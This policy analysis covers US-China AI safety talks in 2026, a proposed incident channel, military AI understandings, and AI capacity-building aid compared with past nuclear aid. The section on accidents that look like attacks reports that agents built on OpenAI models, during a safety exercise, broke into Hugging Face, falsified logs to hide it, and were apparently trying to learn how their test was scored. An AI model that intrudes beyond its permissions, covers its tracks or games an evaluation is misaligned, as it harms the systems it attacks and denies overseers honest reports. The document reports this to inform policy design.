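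The Chinese and White House accounts match closely on substance. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither defines what counts as an incident. China scheduled the next exchange for November, while the White House said it would happen by November. The clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two presidents agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI. Beijing kept writing "AI" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

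Military communication came after the eight items in China's list. The two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", with no mention of AI. The extracts from the American fact sheet omit the memorandum, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the plan to both governments.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Xi had asked for this during the talks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). But the written list commits the two countries only to exchanging views. Trump said at the time that he was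 reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What Bessent reported after Shenzhen

Expectations for the next meeting were modest. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS.

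Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military decisions. The White House had not released an account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

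Bessent made the military claim in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He later described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

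Bessent's phrases would require different amounts of human involvement. Suppose a commander approves an air operation and software then chooses 200 targets. This would satisfy the last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version might require someone to approve every target, which would take an officer ten hours at three minutes per target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, raises the same question of how much involvement is enough. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

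China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, since official Chinese accounts leave out a great deal and Xi's general words about human control are compatible with what Bessent described. But both governments included the 2024 commitment in their written accounts, while the evidence for the broader 2026 one is a statement by an American official who does not run the armed forces. Trump was vaguer, speaking of "joint guardrails" and later of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, other governments should treat it as a report of a conversation rather than an agreement.

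### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel has firmer support, because both governments announced it in writing. It would need four things that neither has described in public.

The first is domestic reporting, which China already requires to some extent. The requirement also has to cover whoever first notices a problem, which may be engineers at the company whose system was attacked rather than at the developer.

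The governments then need to decide how serious an incident must be to justify a call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. If the threshold is low, officials will receive so many notices that they may overlook a serious one. If it is high, they will rarely use the channel and may not trust it in a crisis. One solution is to have several levels, so that officials could exchange minor cases in a monthly summary and telephone about any intrusion into a power grid or hospital network. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

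Each side also needs a contact who understands the technology and can get answers from a laboratory at night. Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, suggested that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The officials who negotiated the channel are poorly placed to operate it, because the US Treasury does not test AI models and China's commerce ministry is not the main regulator of Chinese developers. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the chip controls. Chinese officials might hesitate to tell that department about a failure in a Chinese model.

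The two sides have to protect what they share, since incident reports can reveal weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on this. American officials have a specific reason to worry, because Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and foreign researchers believe Chinese intelligence can see the reports. Chinese officials know that American agencies keep some software flaws secret for their own use. The governments could agree to withhold technical details until the owner has fixed any flaw the incident exposed, and not to base sanctions on a notice. Neither could fully check that the other kept these promises, so early notices would probably contain little more than the time, the target and the fact that the system was out of control.

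### When an accident looks like an attack

The breaches by OpenAI's agents in 2026, including the Australian one mentioned earlier, show why even such a short notice might matter. According to VOA, in July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. The agents were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise.

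An investigator at Hugging Face would have seen hundreds of programs working together, unauthorised entry and an attempt to destroy the evidence, all of which suggest a deliberate attacker in an ordinary intrusion. The evidence that this was an accident was at OpenAI, in the agents' instructions and records of their reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored, which an outsider could hardly have worked out from Hugging Face's computers.

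OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, an American official asked about the attack on 14 July could honestly have denied any knowledge of it. A week later, the same official would have had to admit that an American company was responsible, and Beijing might have taken the first answer for a lie. An incident channel can pass on only what a government knows, so the two governments would also need an agreed way to say that they are still checking.

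Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's side of the AI dialogue with Brookings, expects governments to mistake more system failures for hostile acts as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand (Xiao and colleagues).

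A denial is poor evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would also deny an attack. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more persuasive, since an attacker rarely wants to reveal itself. How persuasive it is depends on whether governments use warnings as cover for attacks. Suppose Beijing first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intrusion is an accident and an 80 per cent chance that it is an attack, and that Washington warns it early in half of all accidents.

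| Washington also sends a false warning in | Chance of an accident, given a warning |
|---|---|
| 5% of attacks | 71% |
| 25% of attacks | 33% |
| 50% of attacks | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that one side can make the channel almost worthless to both by abusing it. In the last row a warning is as likely in an attack as in an accident, so Beijing learns nothing from it. Actions that the other side can observe would add weight to a warning. An American official might announce that a company will stop its agents at a certain time, and Chinese engineers could then see whether the intrusions ended. (A patient attacker could fake this too, but only by giving up the attack for a while.)

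### One channel or two

Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Although this division seems to fit the September arrangements, with AI specialists dealing with accidents and the armed forces with attacks, nobody may know which kind of incident has occurred when one side first calls the other. If a commercial agent breached a Chinese naval network, the incident would be civilian in origin and military in effect. The reverse would be true if a tool escaped from a military cyber unit into a hospital.

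If civilian and military officials shared one channel, they would not have to decide whether an incident was civilian or military before reporting it. But they would bring military secrecy into what should be routine work. A laboratory might be reluctant to send reports through a channel the military monitors, and an army would probably refuse to describe its failures to civilian regulators. Military lines between the two countries have also failed during crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence chiefs.

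Two channels with a shared procedure would probably work better. A civilian office and a military duty officer in each country could use the same short form, and whichever received a notice first would have to pass it to the other within, say, an hour. Wang Yi described a similar division of work after the September summit, with diplomats coordinating, the armed forces holding regular dialogue, and the trade and law-enforcement departments keeping their own contacts. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement presenting the Chinese government's view of the visit, reported his description. Neither government has said how the AI channel and the military memorandum would work together, so an incident that crossed the civilian-military boundary could still go to the wrong office.

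### Whether to insulate the safety talks

Many experts would keep safety talks separate from trade and military disputes. A warning line is most valuable when relations are bad, but that is also when a government would be tempted to suspend it along with everything else. If safety becomes something to bargain with, each side also gains by withholding cooperation it would otherwise want. Xiao argues that treating every AI advance as zero-sum makes safety cooperation hardest when it is most necessary. Sun would start with non-military risks, such as biosecurity and loss of control, and build on the principles already agreed for military AI before attempting detailed military talks.

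China could suspend a safety channel that is part of a military or political package, as it has suspended other talks in disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended several military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Others see advantages in linking safety to larger negotiations. The most practical advantage is attention, because presidents and their closest advisers make time for tariffs and soybeans, whereas a separate meeting of AI specialists may not involve anyone powerful enough to act on its results. Trade talks can also produce easy successes that build trust, a point George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes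 linger*. Linking the issues also gives governments more to bargain with, since one that wants incident reports or inspections might offer tariff cuts or chips in exchange.

The evidence that including AI in trade talks gets leaders' attention is fairly good. The Geneva talks had a delegation devoted to AI but led to no second round under Biden. When Bessent took up the incident channel in the trade talks, both presidents endorsed it within a week. The comparison is imperfect, because by then OpenAI's breaches had made the subject more urgent and Trump was confident of the American lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this confidence gives Trump more freedom to approve AI talks. The 2024 nuclear statement also came from a leaders' meeting, four months after China had suspended arms control talks, which suggests that leaders can sometimes protect a subject when their officials cannot.

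There is much less evidence for leverage. The September lists included both tariffs and AI, but neither government described one as conditional on the other. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, provided they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He did not make the sale conditional on China doing anything for safety. Such bargaining would also be dangerous if a government gave up an effective security control for a promise it could not check.

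The new rule on remote access to chips tested the connection between trade and safety. It appeared three days before the presidents met and took effect on the day of the meeting. Despite Beijing's threat of countermeasures, Xi called for closer work on AI safety, and chips do not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting. So the safety talks survived a serious trade dispute even though trade officials were running them. The governments announced no progress on the details of the incident channel, but the rule is probably not the main reason, because six days before it appeared, Rubio had said there was nothing to announce.

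Diplomacy also influenced chip controls. Head Topics relayed American media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. When asked about the divisions in his administration, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Bessent, who was responsible for AI safety talks with China, was also pressing for tighter controls on it, and had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. He sees no contradiction, and said in his interview that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition. His Chinese counterparts may find the two roles harder to separate.

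The US-China talks on AI safety have gained from sharing officials and summits with trade talks, but nobody has shown that making safety conditional on trade concessions helps. The governments could keep trade officials in charge of negotiations but move the channel's daily work to technical staff, which would reduce the risk that it closes when other talks stop. They could also agree in writing to keep the channel open in that case. China might still break that promise in a crisis over Taiwan, and a future American president might break it after a spy scandal, but suspending the channel would at least require a separate decision.

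They may soon need such a rule, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump expects to see Xi before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). If the truce collapses before the two sides have named contacts outside the trade ministries, the negotiators whose talks have just failed will also be responsible for keeping the incident channel open.

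## Capacity-building: what to offer, to whom and on what conditions

Most governments take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. They encounter the rivalry when they want a computing centre, a language model or a course for their regulators and find both countries eager to supply it. Recipients may use what they get for military or repressive purposes, and suppliers usually want something in return.

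### The offers in late 2026

| Offer | Who pays | What the recipient gets | What the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese training and action plans** | The Chinese government | Courses and seminars | Diplomatic support, and officials who know Chinese products |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | China as host, with member governments | Common standards, open-source tools, a vote | Influence over standards |
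| **American AI Exports Program** | The buyer, sometimes with US government finance | Chips, models, security and applications in one package | Sales, and less use of Chinese technology |
| **UN agencies** | Governments and other donors | Training, help with national strategies | No sales, though donors can favour some topics |
| **AI safety institutes** | Their own governments | Testing methods, joint exercises | Tests in more languages, wider use of their methods |

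China's offer rests on a UN resolution of July 2024. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Capital Ethiopia's *UN General Assembly unanimously adopts resolution to bridge global AI divide* (2024). The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages states that can afford it to provide training, joint laboratories, technical assistance and technology "on mutually agreed terms". It sets up no fund, so support depends on voluntary offers. China also obtained a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which its diplomats can quote against American chip controls. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) had a version of the phrase in its opening sentence.

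In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an action plan that promised ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 China published a broader action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. They included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later at a ceremony described in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

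WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. Chinese companies would benefit if the standards suited their products. China may also gain politically, since becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat", according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

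Xi also pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. Training that many could make a real difference to a small regulator but would not produce a national workforce.

The American AI Exports Program promotes sales and is hardly a form of aid. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires groups of companies to offer five layers together: hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Training is optional. One stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Companies from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, may not join a group or work for it as subcontractors or local partners.

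The programme received 78 applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then it had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's preferred term. American commercial diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu", and the chosen suppliers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). From 30 November, companies can also apply to supply a single deal without offering all five layers.

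Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right about how it works now, many recipients will get easier credit but little else that they could not already have bought. The largest deals also go to countries that need little help. In late November the United States agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

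UN agencies have far less money. UNESCO trains judges and civil servants and helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global AI fund. The AI safety institutes offer narrower help. Their international network, which includes Kenya, published a joint test of language models in 2025 that covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. It found that safeguards worked somewhat less well outside English. A Kenyan ministry could clearly use that finding, and it would be hard to turn into a weapon.

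### What recipients want

Recipients mostly ask for access first. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 calls for investment in data, computing and skills as well as protection from AI's risks. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, 20 times what Guterres later sought for the whole world. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind", according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The diplomat's wording was wary, but he or she also said China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that Chinese experts have advised Beijing to study these countries' needs.

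They also worry about dependence, and more than one supplier raises this concern. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI imported from Western companies often fits African problems badly and holds back local products. Chile's national AI centre and its partners across Latin America have built a regional language model, Latam-GPT, partly to reduce such dependence. They started from an open-weight model by the American company Meta, so they still rely on Meta for future versions, but Meta cannot switch off the one they have.

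Malaysia has felt pressure from both sides. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Since November 2026 Malaysia has also faced the new American licensing rule for advanced chips, which appeared on the same day as the menu of American packages. The rule covers Indonesia and Brazil too, both founding members of WAICO.

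Recipients do not reject safety conditions in principle. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But the AI governance guide that Southeast Asian governments adopted in 2024 is voluntary and was written with business in mind. Foreign conditions are also harder to accept when the supplier's own army uses the same models without outside checks. Conditions that also protect the recipient, such as a right to leave the supplier, are easier to defend at home.

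### Civilian texts that leave out armed forces

Most international texts on AI contain a military exclusion. The main ones adopted in 2024 put it as follows.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| **UN resolution 78/265** (led by the United States) | Covers AI systems "in the non-military domain" |
| **UN resolution 78/311** (led by China) | "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes" |
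| **EU AI Act, Article 2(3)** | Leaves out systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| **Council of Europe convention on AI, Article 3(4)** | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" |

Unlike the UN texts, the European ones also address national security. The EU exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private company runs the system. The Council of Europe convention does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect human rights law.

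Governments discuss military AI in separate forums. The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 calls for legal reviews, careful testing and a way to shut down military systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is not binding and China has not endorsed it. A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same year. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul in 2024, which about 60 countries supported. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

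In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so it mostly starts a discussion rather than setting rules.

### What an exclusion does and does not do

The voting record is good evidence that leaving out armed forces makes agreement easier. Both civilian resolutions passed by consensus, with the United States and China supporting each other's texts, while the military texts each lacked support from at least one of Russia, China and the United States. Armed forces will not let inspectors examine their software in order to secure training for a health ministry. Exclusions also suit aid agencies, because military equipment does not count as official aid under OECD rules. *Moving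 Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School based on 714 documents from international bodies, makes a related case for cooperating in specific domains without first agreeing on broad principles.

However, the exclusion leaves many dual-use systems unsupervised when they become most dangerous. The EU Act covers a camera system that police use to find stolen cars, but not an identical system that an intelligence service uses only for national security. A product sold for both purposes remains covered, which closes the easiest loophole. The separate military track does little to fill the gap, because its texts are voluntary and the two largest AI powers have not joined the latest one.

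The UN exclusions limit what the resolutions cover, but they do not forbid anyone to use aid for military purposes. A government that received a computing centre for crop research and then gave it to its air force would not violate resolution 78/311. The American programme does not exclude military use, since its rules list defence among the possible applications, alongside education and farming. The review does consider end uses and end users, but companies may apply before they know who the end user will be.

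A military exclusion is worth having in a declaration, but it offers almost no protection in an aid programme. A supplier that wants to prevent military use has to prohibit it in the contract and find some way to check compliance.

### What happened with civilian nuclear aid

Nuclear suppliers have used such contracts since the 1950s. They gave dozens of countries reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use, which inspectors later checked. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

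In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical by studying more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argued that civilian aid makes a bomb cheaper to build and makes leaders more confident that they can build one. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk.

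Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found something similar in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of technical cooperation by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that also inspects nuclear sites. The agency supports cancer treatment and crop research as well as nuclear power. Countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for producing and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so providing aid through an international body did not guarantee safety.

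Christoph Bluth and three co-authors challenged Fuhrmann's argument in the journal *International Security* in 2010. One objection to the argument is that most recipients never tried to build a bomb. Another is that cause and effect may run the other way, because a government that secretly wants a weapon has good reason to ask for civilian help. One of the co-authors, Matthew Kroenig, had found in separate research that help with the most sensitive steps, such as enriching uranium, made countries more likely to get the bomb. On that view, suppliers should worry about a few kinds of aid rather than all aid.

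Most recipients of nuclear aid never start a weapons programme, but this does not refute Fuhrmann. Suppose 2 in 100 countries without aid start one and 6 in 100 with aid do. Recipients would then be three times as likely to start a programme, although 94 in 100 never do. A more serious objection is that leaders who already wanted weapons may have sought aid for that reason. Statistical controls for threats and wealth can reduce this problem, but no dataset records what leaders secretly intended when they asked for a reactor.

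In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller studied nuclear power programmes rather than agreements and found that countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that power programmes add technical ability but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because a country with reactors depends on foreign fuel and parts. He and Fuhrmann could both be right, since many agreements cover research or training and never lead to a power station.

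The studies offer limited but useful lessons for AI. Brown and Kaplow found that the kind of aid mattered, as did Kroenig, and it probably matters for AI too. A course on reporting incidents would contribute much less to building a weapon than a computing cluster would. Fuhrmann's finding on training is a reason not to assume that knowledge is harmless, though training a nuclear physicist contributes more directly to bomb-making than training an auditor does to missile guidance.

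Miller's explanation is harder to apply to AI. A cloud provider can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, much as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries, but a company that publishes a model's weights can do neither. Recipients also resent the features that give a supplier some control over AI aid, because they see them as dependence.

Nuclear aid and AI aid differ most in what suppliers are trying to prevent. Most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons, so inspectors can look for a forbidden activity. Countries have made no such promise about military AI, and nearly every army will use some. Conditions on AI aid therefore have to name particular users and uses.

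### Conditions for different kinds of aid

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how much a recipient would have to add before the aid became useful for military or repressive purposes.

| Aid | How easily a recipient could repurpose it | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting and procurement review** | With difficulty | Public course materials, trainees from several institutions |
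| **Model evaluation skills** | Partly, since testers learn how to get more out of a model | Named institutions, public tests, no training in weapons or offensive hacking |
| **Computing and models** | Easily | Named end user, usage records, yearly audit, right to change supplier |
| **Public-security systems** | Little or no change needed | All of the above, plus a legal basis, search logs, limits on storage and independent complaints |

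Officials trained to review purchases can ask a supplier where data will go and what leaving the contract would cost. Donors have little reason to restrict this training, even for governments they distrust. It is also the aid most likely to make other aid safer, because those officials will later write the contracts. A supplier might use the course to promote its own products, so the materials should be public.

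Evaluation carries some of the same leakage risks as joint research with a rival. But the useful tests for most ministries check whether a model gives correct medical advice in a local language or treats applicants fairly, and neither requires sensitive methods.

Limiting how much computing is offered prevents only some misuse. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 operations, which is too slow to train a frontier model, but recipients could still use them to adapt a published model for surveillance within days. A contract should therefore name the institution that may use the chips and require a record of who used them and for how long. An auditor can compare that record with the power bill and ask about any large gap. Auditors will miss small-scale misuse, and nobody can audit a downloaded model once it has been taken off site.

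A right to change supplier protects the recipient. It means that the recipient can export its data in a common format, receives full documentation and knows in advance what leaving will cost. It also helps to keep the supplier honest about remote access, since a recipient that can leave has some leverage when it complains.

Public-security systems need the strictest conditions because they can do harm even when they work as designed. Naming the end user does little to prevent this when that user is the police force that follows protesters. Since Carter and Carter found that Huawei's transfers increased repression only in autocracies, a supplier should ask whether a court could stop misuse, and refuse the sale if none could, even if the buyer promises in the contract not to misuse the system.

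A government that dislikes these conditions may buy from someone else. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, addressed this problem after India's 1974 test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common conditions. The United States and China are unlikely to do this for AI soon, and their companies compete too directly to want it. Regional organisations could help by publishing standard contract clauses for their members. If ten African governments all required usage records and a right to leave, an American or Chinese company would find it harder to play one against another. Such clauses would protect recipients from suppliers more than citizens from their governments, because few governments ask for restrictions on their own police.

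### A ministry chooses between two packages

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a health ministry wants software in two local languages to help nurses in rural clinics. An American group offers cloud computing, a model, security and a clinic application for $40 million over five years. A Chinese group offers local servers, an open-weight model, an application and 50 training places for $30 million, but only if the interior ministry also buys a camera system for the capital.

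The ministry takes the security software and clinic application from the American group, buys its own servers and runs the Chinese model on them. A domestic company connects the parts, and a safety institute helps test the model's advice in both languages. The total cost is $33 million, including audits. The ministry turns down the Chinese discount, so parliament will consider the cameras separately.

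American rules complicate this plan but do not prevent it. An approved group cannot include a Chinese model in its package, but a customer does not have to buy every layer. The domestic company must not be Chinese-owned if it works for the American group. In Indonesia or Brazil, the ministry might also have to wait for an American licence for the chips.

Whether the mixture is worth choosing depends on how likely a supplier is to withdraw, for example because of sanctions. Replacing either complete package would cost $20 million. In the mixture, replacing the American parts would cost $5 million and the Chinese parts $4 million, because the downloaded model would keep running. If each supplier has the same chance *p* of withdrawing, the expected cost in millions is 30 + 20*p* for the Chinese package and 33 + 9*p* for the mixture. The mixture is cheaper than the Chinese package when *p* is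 above 3/11, or about 27 per cent, and in this example it is always cheaper than the American package. A ministry that expected calm relations might reasonably choose the Chinese package on price, but the cameras are a reason not to.

The contracts name the ministry's clinical department as the only user, give the national audit office the usage records and require both suppliers to ask permission before connecting remotely. Then the army's medical service asks to join. Under a strict military exclusion, the ministry would have to refuse, although army nurses treat the same illnesses as civilian ones. The ministry could let the service use the software but keep the army's records on a separate server, since a foreign supplier would learn a good deal about the army from a list of sick soldiers by unit.
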